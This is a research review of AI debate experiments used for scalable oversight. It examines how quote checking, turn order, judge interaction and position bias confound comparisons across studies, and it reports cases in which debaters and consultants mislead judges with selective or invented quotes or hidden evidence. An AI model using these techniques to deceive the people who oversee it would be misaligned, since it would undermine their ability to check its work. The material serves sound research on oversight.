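# Quote checking, turn structure and judge interaction as confounds in AI debate experiments

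## What does a debate experiment measure, and when does one of its rules become a confound?

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The debaters are usually two copies of one AI model, though some experiments have used people, and the judge can be a person or a weaker model. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check alone.

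Researchers have tested debate since 2018, with mixed results (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The experiments also follow different rules, so an effect of the rules can be mistaken for evidence about whether debate works. Separating the two requires being clear about what a debate experiment measures.

### What debate is for

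Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit on human feedback. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but some flaws are too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed and need criticism in turn. The proposal turns this regress into a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

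Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows only this one line of argument, which two opponents, each trying to win, thought decisive. If both played well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out. The scheme rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, which debate experiments try to answer.

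The purpose of debate has changed little since. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) describes training an AI research agent to be honest through debates in which one superhuman system points out flaws in another's outputs. Both proposals use debate for training, but most experiments are inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt existing models to debate and never train them on the judge's verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) treats the judge's accuracy in this setting as a proxy for how well the verdicts would work as a training signal.

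### One debate, from question to verdict

To score a debate, the experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge does not. Experimenters often arrange this with a hidden-passage task, a reading task in which the debaters see the source text and the judge doesn't. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used one with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In 91% of their debates, the judge started with little idea which answer was right, giving each of the two a probability between 45% and 55%.

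The texts usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers pick its hard questions, which readers with unlimited time answer correctly and most readers with 45 seconds get wrong. Of the four options, they keep the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers marked as the best distractor.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this with GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. One debate was about a science-fiction story in which the narrator, J.F. Corrigan, meets a man named Ildwar Gorb, and the question was what Corrigan thinks of him. Two copies of the model read the whole story (typically about 7,000 tokens, or word fragments), and each received one answer to defend. In every round, both wrote a speech of at most 150 words without seeing what the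 other was writing. For the main tests, the model drafted sixteen versions of each speech, and a copy that had not read the story picked the most persuasive.

A debater who wants to show that Corrigan distrusts Gorb might quote his curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Software strips the punctuation and capitals from the quotation, looks for the same string in the story, and marks the quote as verified if it finds a match or unverified if it doesn't. This confirms only that the words appear in the story, so the debaters can still argue about whether they show distrust. After three rounds, the judge picks an answer. The judge sees the question, both answers and the transcript, but never the story, and is told to trust only verified quotes.

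Studies differ on four choices in this procedure. The first is quote checking, which determines whether the judge can tell a genuine quotation from an invented one. The second is the number of rounds, which determines how often a debater can answer the other side. Each debater gives one speech per round. The third is turn structure. Under simultaneous turns, both debaters see only earlier rounds when they write, while under sequential turns, the second debater also sees the first debater's speech from the current round. The fourth is the judge's role. In static debate the judge only reads the finished transcript, while in interactive debate the judge can speak between rounds.

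### Accuracy, and what to compare it with

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Random guessing between two options scores 50% on average, but a score of 76% is hard to interpret alone. The judge may have guessed from the wording of the options, or a language model may have seen the story in its training data. The unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the answer options, captures both effects. The full-text ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who reads the passage. Khan and colleagues call these the naive and the expert judge, and Kenton and colleagues call them QA without article and QA with article.

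Carro and colleagues instead ask each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it, and use the judge's prior belief as the unaided baseline.

An unaided judge gets no help at all, so a gain over that baseline might come from the clash between two debaters or merely from seeing some of the story. Hence a second comparison, consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One expert argues for one assigned answer, right half the time, and the judge questions it. Accuracy in consultancy is the average over the two assignments:

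accuracy(consultancy) = ½ × [accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong]

Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. It also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

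However, Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) share this concern in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and let their consultant argue for the answer it produced itself, which is called open consultancy. Another alternative, double consultancy, keeps the two sides of a debate but removes the rebuttals. Two experts argue for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both.

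Khan and colleagues' results from 2024 show how much rides on the choice:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only (unaided baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full text (ceiling) | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate added 28 points over the unaided baseline for both the model judge and the human judges. It added 22 points over consultancy for the model judge and 10 for the human judges, so models appear to benefit more from debate than people do only when consultancy is the comparison. The human baseline is the least certain of these figures because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison later in 2024 with different models and additional reading tasks, and debate again beat both consultancy and the unaided baseline for all but their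 weakest judge.

A statement about the effect of debate therefore has to name its comparison. It has to name its rules as well. Writing r for the whole set of rules in force:

effect(r) = accuracy(debate, r) − accuracy(comparison, r)

The r appears twice on the right-hand side, and most of the trouble with rules comes from forgetting one of the two.

### Confounds and moderators

Suppose the arms of a study, the conditions it compares, run under different rules: debate under r and consultancy under some other set s. The difference that the researchers observe is then

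accuracy(debate, r) − accuracy(consultancy, s) = effect(r) + [accuracy(consultancy, r) − accuracy(consultancy, s)]

The bracketed term is the effect of the rule change on consultancy. It has nothing to do with debate, but the headline number includes it. This is a confound, a difference between compared conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the observed result.

Judge questions are a real example of a rule that can become a confound. In Khan and colleagues' static arms, a model questioned the consultant between rounds but nobody questioned the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues kept the same asymmetry. It is hard to predict whether this understates or overstates the effect of debate, because good questions would help the consultancy judge, while poor ones could waste the consultant's words. Khan and colleagues also ran both protocols with a human asking the questions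 throughout. Debate still did better (p = 0.048, against p = 0.001 in the static arms), so the asymmetry cannot explain the whole result.

Applying the same rule to both arms may not make them comparable. A limit of 150 words per speech yields 300 words a round from two debaters but 150 from one consultant. Khan and colleagues therefore allowed the consultant 300, and Michael and colleagues likewise doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotations. Turn timing can't be matched at all, since a consultant has no opponent to write before or after. It makes more sense to treat simultaneous and sequential debate as two versions of debate, each with its own effect.

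Comparing two studies can introduce a confound even if neither study has one on its own. Suppose one team reports a large effect and another a small one, and a reader attributes the difference to the second team's newer models. If the teams also used different rules, the rules could have caused the difference. For this kind of reason, Michael and colleagues decline to compare their accuracy figures directly with those of earlier QuALITY debates. Elasky and colleagues say that differences in protocol, task and judge make direct comparison across the literature difficult.

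A rule that is identical in both arms of a single study can't be a confound in that study, because it isn't a difference between the things compared. The study's estimate of effect(r) therefore stands. But effect(r) may be large under one set of rules and close to zero under another. A rule that changes the size or direction of the effect is a moderator, and a study that holds it constant can't show how the effect would differ if the rule changed.

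Other things besides the rules can moderate debate's effect, and the clearest recent examples involve the judge. Carro and colleagues gave human and model judges debates between copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, under one set of rules. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the model judges, in the simplest version of the test, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance (p = 0.068). Elasky and colleagues used code and logic puzzles and a format in which the second debater may agree with the first. They found that debate improved the verdicts for three of their five pairings of debater and judge and did nothing for the other two. The judge is not a confound in these experiments, but a reader who saw results from only one judge would draw the wrong general conclusion.

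### An invented example

In this made-up example, two teams run the same debate experiment with the same models, judges and questions, except that Study A checks quotes in both arms and Study B checks them in neither.

| Invented figures | Debate | Consultancy | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, quotes checked | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Study B, quotes unchecked | 66% | 64% | 2 points |

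Both studies correctly measure the effect of debate under their own rules, and neither is confounded. Someone who reads only Study A concludes that debate makes judges 12 points more accurate than consultancy does, and recommends it for disputes in which no software can check the evidence, where the gain would be 2 points. Someone who reads only Study B concludes that adding a second debater barely improves accuracy, and decides against debate in a setting with a searchable source text, where it would have raised accuracy by 12 points.

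Someone who reads both studies can still draw the wrong conclusion if they miss the quote-checking rule. If Study B had come two years later and used stronger models, debate would seem to stop working as models improve. Quote checking would then be a confound as well as a moderator, because it would differ between the studies of weaker and stronger models.

Finally, imagine a third team that checks the debaters' quotes but not the consultant's. It compares 80% with 64% and reports an advantage of 16 points. There are two equally good ways to divide those points between debate and quote checking. The first attributes 12 points to debate and 4 to giving the consultancy judge checked quotes (64% to 68%). The second attributes 2 points to debate and 14 to giving the debate judge checked quotes (66% to 80%). The third team can't choose between them because it never measured the other two cells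 of the table.

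## How do the rules differ between published studies, and could that explain why they disagree?

Debate did not help human judges in the first two experiments on QuALITY, both by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022). *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* gave judges one argument for each answer, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a rebuttal to each argument. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help.

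The rules changed between experiments, so they could explain the disagreement. But the debaters, the judges, the judges' access to the story and the baseline for debate also changed, and none of the three experiments separates the effects of these changes.

### The rules, study by study

The table below compares the five papers whose rules matter most for this disagreement. "Not in the paper" means the detail is in neither the main text nor the appendices, although it might be in the code or data.

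| Study | Debaters; judges | Quote checking | Rounds and turns | What the judge can do | Limit per speech | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers; crowdworkers | Writers highlight snippets in the story, so all are genuine | 1; the two sides write independently | Read, and search the story for 90 seconds | 500 characters, plus 1–3 snippets of up to 250 | Main text; highlighting tool in an appendix |
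| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers; selected freelancers | Same | 2; rebuttal writers see only the first round | Read, and search the story, within 5 minutes | First round as above; rebuttals not in the paper | Main text and appendices |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters, or GPT-4; people | The platform highlights verbatim quotes | Judge decides (2.7 on average between humans); simultaneous openings, then sequential turns | Comment every round and end the debate | 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotes | Main text; GPT-4's instructions in an appendix |
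| Khan and colleagues | Models; people or models | Software marks quotes as verified or unverified | 3; simultaneous | Read only, or comment between rounds | 150 words, with a minimum | Main text; minimum and matching method in appendices |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models; equally strong or weaker models | A tool checks quotes in reading tasks; other tasks have no source text | Fixed number; modelled on Khan and colleagues | Read only | Modelled on Khan and colleagues | Main text; differences from Khan and colleagues in an appendix |

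The last two rows are the most alike because Kenton and colleagues reused Khan and colleagues' set-up and prompts wherever they could. Both studies found in 2024 that debate beats consultancy on QuALITY. Because the rules changed so little, this agreement is evidence that the result holds for other models, but it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold under other rules.

Four more studies depart from this pattern in other ways. Two train their debaters: Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update on debate research at the AI company Anthropic, which Khan and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own work, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The other two are the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues.

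| Study | Debaters; judges | Distinctive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Models trained by reinforcement learning; models | A single turn on QuALITY, with quotes matched to the text |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Models trained to win debates; models | Two turns, plus a one-turn version with its own trained model |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models; weaker models | Code and logic puzzles; the second debater may agree with the first |
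| Carro and colleagues | Copies of Claude Opus 4.5; people and models | Each judge answers before and after the debate |

### Gaps and inconsistencies in the reporting

The main rules are usually easy to find, but smaller details are harder, and some papers give two values for the same detail. In the main text of the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues report hiring ten writers, but in an appendix they report twelve. Khan and colleagues give the minimum speech length as 60 words in one place and 70 in another. Neither discrepancy is likely to affect the results.

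The length of the 2022 rebuttals could matter more. The one-turn study limited arguments to 500 characters, but the two-turn paper gives no limit for rebuttals. In the one-turn study, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, whether or not it was correct. If one side tended to write longer rebuttals, length alone could have changed some verdicts.

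The length limits for AI debaters are similarly unclear in Michael and colleagues' study. Human debaters could write up to 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The instructions for GPT-4 give the same two numbers in words, which would allow roughly five times as much text. However, a footnote says that the team divided the character limit on quotes by five to get a limit in words. If GPT-4 did have five times the space, speech length would be a confound in any comparison between human and AI debaters. The transcripts suggest that it did not, since two GPT-4 debaters together wrote an average of 1,188 characters per round, slightly less than the 1,319 that two humans wrote.

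### The two experiments that found no benefit

For the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A writer argued for one of two answers to a question and backed the argument with snippets from the story. Neither side saw the other's argument.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They could open the whole story for only 90 seconds, and clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story, so this was not a hidden-passage task. Some judges saw the story, the snippets and the arguments, some saw only the story and the snippets, and some saw only the story.

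Judges were more accurate with the snippets, but adding arguments did not help further. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped using them after finding them misleading.

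Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers hadn't responded to each other. An argument may look convincing until somebody points out what it omits. So they reused the arguments in a second experiment and hired new writers to rebut them.

One question in the second experiment is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the story, the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted this line and argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The quote was genuine but the interpretation was wrong, and rebuttals are supposed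 to expose this kind of error.

Parrish and colleagues also improved the judging. They tried out 32 freelancers, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could now abstain, and answered once after reading the arguments and again after reading the rebuttals. Even so, debate did not help:

| What the judge had | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and snippets, first judgement | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
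| Story, snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Story and snippets, second judgement | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In a further set of judgements, the payments were changed so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges then abstained much more often, but the arguments and rebuttals still made no reliable difference.

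Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. When members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals out of ten, every type averaged above seven. They also found that 90% of the rebuttals for the correct answer and 85% of those for the wrong one clearly responded to the other side.

### The experiment that found a benefit

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment from February to August 2023 with 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the rest were members of the research team. Participants judged many debates, learned the right answer after each one, and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

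The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. After the opening speeches, each debater had to answer the opponent and the judge, who could ask for evidence or say what was still unclear. The judge decided when the debate ended, so a debater who made a weak claim could not be sure of having the last word.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. The human consultants were good at deception, persuading the judge 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

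### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Michael and colleagues discuss three main differences from the earlier experiments: debates had no fixed length, judges could talk to the debaters, and judges could not read the story. They also mention that they selected questions differently. A fuller list is longer:

| | 2022 experiments | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | Whole story for a limited time | Only the quoted excerpts |
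| Time to judge | 90 seconds, later 5 minutes | No limit |
| Length of debate | One argument, later one rebuttal | Until the judge ends it |
| Replies | A new writer attacks the old argument | The same debater defends earlier claims |
| Judge's comments | None | Every round |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Debaters' incentive | Cash for each judge won over, with more for a wrong answer | Leaderboard rank, based on the judge's final probability |
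| Judges | Crowdworkers, later selected freelancers | The participants themselves, with months of practice |
| Questions | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | Questions that hurried readers got wrong and that need more context |
| Comparison | The same evidence without arguments | Consultancy |

This list omits quote checking because it hardly changed between the studies. Writers in the 2022 one-turn study highlighted their snippets directly in the story, so judges could trust them as much as the certified quotes of 2023. The amount of evidence was also similar. Each argument in the one-turn study came with an average of 2.4 snippets of up to 250 characters, so two arguments could provide about 1,200 characters. Human debaters in 2023 quoted about 360 new characters per round, or just under 1,000 over an average debate. Automatic quote checks are therefore a poor explanation for this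 disagreement, though they may matter a great deal elsewhere.

Access to the story is a more likely explanation. A judge in 2022 who doubted the claim about bounty hunters could search the text for them, while a judge in 2023 would have had to rely on the other debater. Access also raises the starting point. Judges with only the story and 90 seconds were right on about two thirds of the questions, whereas most judges in 2023 began close to 50%. Debate therefore had less room to help in 2022, and judges had less reason to pay attention to it.

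The length of the time limit probably didn't matter much. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues varied it between 60 and 120 seconds and saw almost no difference in accuracy. They left open whether a much longer limit would help, but the five-minute limit in their second experiment produced no benefit either.

The two-turn experiment also makes it unlikely that a rebuttal is enough on its own, but it tested rebuttals only with judges who could search the story. Rebuttals might do much more for judges who can't, because only the opponent can tell those judges what a quote leaves out. In that case, the benefit in 2023 couldn't be divided between rebuttals and hiding the story, since neither change would have worked without the other.

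The same applies to the remaining changes. For example, skilled debaters might make the judge's questions more useful, and practised judges might ask better ones. If each of the ten rows in the table were a choice between two options, there would be 1,024 possible experiments, and these three studies cover three of them. To credit the benefit to any one rule, we would need two experiments that differ only in that rule, but the 2022 and 2023 experiments differ in several. Later studies haven't filled this gap, because Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both hid the story from the judge in their QuALITY debates.

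### The experiments also measured different effects

The results may not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. The 2022 work found no benefit from adding arguments when the judge already had evidence chosen by both sides. The 2023 work found a benefit from having two opposing experts rather than one expert who may be lying.

Both results could be true of the same debates. If a judge can't open the story, quotes from both sides might by themselves make that judge much more accurate than one who hears from a single dishonest consultant, while the surrounding arguments add nothing. Debate would then beat consultancy and still show no benefit in the comparison that Parrish and colleagues made. Khan and colleagues saw part of this pattern in 2024, when their model judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

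The one-turn results depend on which groups of judges are compared. Judges who saw snippets and arguments did worse than those who saw only snippets, by between 1.6 and 4.6 points depending on the type of question. They did better than judges who had only the story, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. The paper's title reflects the first comparison. The second is more relevant to whether people should get help from two debaters or search the text on their own.

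Someone would have to run the missing arms to settle whether the two teams really disagree. Michael and colleagues had no arm in which the judge saw both sides' quotes without their arguments, and neither of the 2022 experiments had a consultancy arm.

### Debater skill as a rival explanation

Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, in place of the human experts. The judges were people from the same group, and the rules were almost the same. The benefit disappeared:

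| Experts | Debate | Consultancy | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

This suggests that the debaters, rather than the rules, explain the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. If debate needs skilled debaters, replacing freelance writers with a university debate team could have produced a benefit under the 2022 rules too.

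Still, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Half of the 12-point drop in debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges doing better in consultancy with GPT-4 than with people. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, perhaps because spotting an obvious lie revealed the answer.

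The samples are also small, with 76 to 154 sessions per cell. If the sessions are independent, the 12-point change has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. And the team added the GPT-4 arms only in July 2023, after the mix of participants had changed.

In November 2023, Khan and colleagues ran a pilot with human judges and the same version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues had used, without selecting the most persuasive speeches. Debate beat consultancy, as it did in all their other experiments that compared the two. A weak model alone therefore doesn't explain why Michael and colleagues found no benefit. But the pilot also used different prompts, judges and several different rules, and any of these could have made up for the model's weaknesses.

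But that pilot has its own confound. Khan and colleagues didn't double the consultants' word limit until December 2023, so debate transcripts in the pilot could be longer than consultancy transcripts. Debate still did better than consultancy after the change, but by then they had also switched to GPT-4-Turbo and begun selecting the best of several speeches.

The clearest evidence that skill matters comes from an experiment they ran in January 2024. With human judges and fixed debates, they replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which had done worse in a debater tournament. Judges were less accurate with these weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The questions were different, so their difficulty may explain some of the drop. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate on a range of tasks, though the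 effect was smaller than in earlier work.

Debater skill and the rules are thus both plausible causes of the change from 2022 to 2023. They may also work together, because in an open-ended debate a false claim hurts the debater who makes it only if the opponent is good enough to expose it.

### A detail that the paper left out

Some papers don't report all of their rules. Kenton and colleagues learned only through private communication that the correct answer always came first when Khan and colleagues judged debates in a single order.

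Such a detail could matter a lot because many model judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for where it appears. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a* when the correct answer comes first and with probability *b* when it comes second. Then:

accuracy with the correct answer always first = *a*

accuracy averaged over both orders = ½ × (*a* + *b*)

The single-order score is too high by ½ × (*a* − *b*) if the judge favours the first position, and too low if it favours the second. In an extreme case, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose answer A. If answer A were always correct, this judge would score 100% regardless of what the debaters argued. Its average score over both orders would be 50%.

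Khan and colleagues' main accuracy results can't be explained, even in part, by the correct answer always coming first. Their model judges read every debate twice, once in each order, so any advantage from having the correct answer first is offset by a disadvantage when it comes second. For human judges, who read each debate only once, the team randomised the answers' positions.

Averaging over both orders removes the points a judge gains from a favourable order, but it doesn't make the judge any better. A judge that changes its verdict whenever the order changes gets one right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing. Position bias therefore moves the average score towards 50%. This effect was largest for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so some of the gap between it and stronger judges may come from position bias rather than a worse understanding of the arguments.

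Order could also have affected how Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive speeches. The copy of the model that picked among the drafts rated each one next to a placeholder reply from the other side. If the correct debater was always in the first position, a bias toward that position would have raised the ratings of all its drafts. This should rarely change which draft won, since a debater's drafts competed only with each other, but it would make comparisons between the ratings of correct and incorrect debaters misleading. Khan and colleagues make that comparison, and note that position bias may explain part of the large gap they found with GPT-4-Base.

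This detail matters most to anyone who reuses the single-order setting. A team that tested a new judge in that setting couldn't separate the judge's accuracy from its preference for the first answer. If the team then compared the score with Khan and colleagues' two-order average, the new judge could look better or worse purely because of the order. The error may be small, since Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judging in both orders had little effect on their judges' accuracy, but it would be larger for a judge with a stronger position bias.

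## How much of debate's benefit comes from automatically checked quotes?

Three of the teams that found debate helpful on QuALITY (Michael et al., 2023; Khan et al., 2024; Kenton et al., 2024) gave the judge a way to recognise genuine quotations. Their judges couldn't read the story, so some of the improvement may come from seeing reliable pieces of it rather than from hearing two sides argue. If so, debate might help much less in disputes where software can't check the evidence.

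### How the tool works

Khan and colleagues instructed the debater to put tags around any words it copies from the story. Their quote tool then searches the story for the tagged words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and replaces the debater's tags with "verified" or "unverified" ones. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow instead of the tags. The tool doesn't check quotations that the debater forgets to tag, and the judge is supposed to treat them as unverified.

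Matching is all or nothing. A quote with one wrong word fails just as an invented one does, and so does a quote that joins two sentences and drops the words between them. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a similarly strict check, which marked quotes as unverified even when the debater had made an innocent copying error. Removing punctuation makes the check less strict, but it can hide a change of meaning, because "He was guilty?" and "He was guilty." become the same string.

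The wording of the instructions also matters. Kenton and colleagues asked their debaters for "passages" because models asked for "quotes" often looked only for things a character had said, and so found nothing to quote in articles without characters.

The quote-checking tool also affects what debaters write. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters could see in later rounds which of their opponent's quotes had failed the check, and their instructions told them to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotes. The tool also checked all sixteen drafts of a speech before another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Debaters that used this kind of selection averaged more verified quotes than the same models without it.

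This last detail bears on the paper's main claim, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. When the judge can see which quotes are genuine, debaters can persuade it by finding good evidence. If the judge couldn't see this, picking the most persuasive draft might favour convincing fake quotes. The experiments on persuasiveness all used the quote-checking tool, so they can't rule this out.

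### Limits on quoted text

If debaters could quote without limit, they could show the judge the whole story, and the judge would no longer need the debate. Michael and colleagues limited quotes to 250 characters per speech, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges also lost a little of their score for every extra round they requested.

Khan and colleagues counted quotes towards the limit of 150 words per speech, so debaters had to choose between evidence and explanation. Radhakrishnan set no limit on quotes and planned to add one if debaters started to quote much more, but they didn't, even after training.

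These choices affect how much of the judge's accuracy could come from reading the source. Judges would probably reach more accurate verdicts with a 2,000-character quote limit than with a 250-character one, even if the arguments were no better.

### What a match leaves open

A quote that matches the text may still not support the debater's answer, and the surrounding text may contradict the quote. In the 2022 debate about the alien ship, for example, the line about keeping the passengers unharmed was genuine but had nothing to do with bounty hunters.

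A debater can also change the meaning of a quote by cutting it short. In the debate about what Corrigan thinks of Gorb, one draft speech quotes Corrigan as thinking, "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." If that sentence is in the story, the fragment "I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" would also pass the check, and a debater could use it to argue that Corrigan admires Gorb.

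Michael and colleagues' platform gave judges a little more context by listing all the quotes in the order they appear in the story. This helps a judge see how the quoted events fit together, but not what happens between them.

Leaving out passages altogether is harder to detect, since every quote the judge sees may be genuine and fairly presented. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which their human judges chose the wrong answer and recorded what had gone wrong. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and the causes differed sharply:

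| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | Not applicable |
| The expert defending the correct answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| The expert defending the correct answer didn't respond adequately to the opponent | Not applicable | 26% |
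| The expert defending the correct answer used unverified quotes | 3% | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a verdict could have several causes. The table leaves out some of the rarer causes.

In a consultancy, a judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues found the same problem with human consultants in 2023, and attributed 52% of the wrong verdicts in those consultancies to hidden evidence. A quote checker can't solve this because it checks only the quotes the consultant chooses to show.

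In a debate, checked quotes and a second debater may help more together than separately, because the opponent can quote a passage that the first debater left out, and the check lets the judge trust the quote.

One result from Michael and colleagues fits this explanation. Their judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, even though the debates used only 61% as much quoted text. The amount of evidence therefore can't explain the advantage, though it might come from which evidence was quoted. The comparison is imperfect because judges decided when to stop and may have ended a debate early when the answer was already clear.

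### How much human judges relied on quotes

In late 2023, after their fourth experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues surveyed the judges. Sixteen of the 21 replied, and 13 of those (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

The error analysis is consistent with this. Poor quotes from the debater defending the correct answer contributed to two thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about 8% of all debates. Often the debater failed to use a line from the story that would have proved the correct answer or disproved an opponent's claim. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotes from earlier rounds.

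The survey and the error analysis both have limits. People aren't always right about what persuaded them, and the survey came before the final experiment, which used different settings. The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, and the researchers already knew the right answer when they looked for better quotes, so a quote that seemed decisive to them might not have changed the judge's mind.

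In the debates the judge got wrong, the debater who was right never used unverified quotes. GPT-4-Turbo rarely misquoted the story, and its problem as a debater was usually its choice of genuine quotes. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented quotes more often.

### Arguments without quotes, and quotes without arguments

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested how much quotes contribute by removing parts of the experts' speeches. They ran debate and consultancy with arguments only, with quotes only, and with the usual mixture of both. GPT-4-Turbo played both the experts and the judge, and each expert speech was the most persuasive of sixteen drafts.

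In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with the usual mixture of arguments and quotes, and most accurate with quotes alone. The researchers argue that experts defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that free text of any kind makes those experts more persuasive. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because a mixture is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

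How much of debate's benefit comes from quotes depends on the baseline. The unaided judge never sees quotes, so any accuracy that debate loses without them reduces its gain over the unaided baseline by the same amount. Quotes therefore account for part of that gain, at least for this judge.

The advantage over consultancy is more complicated, because quotes improve consultancy too:

contribution of quotes = [accuracy(debate, both) − accuracy(consultancy, both)] − [accuracy(debate, arguments only) − accuracy(consultancy, arguments only)]

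If removing quotes lowered judge accuracy by 15 points in both debate and consultancy, quotes would contribute nothing to debate's advantage, even though they made the judge much more accurate. If it lowered accuracy by 15 points in debate and 5 in consultancy, quotes would contribute 10 points to that advantage. The order of the three versions is consistent with either case.

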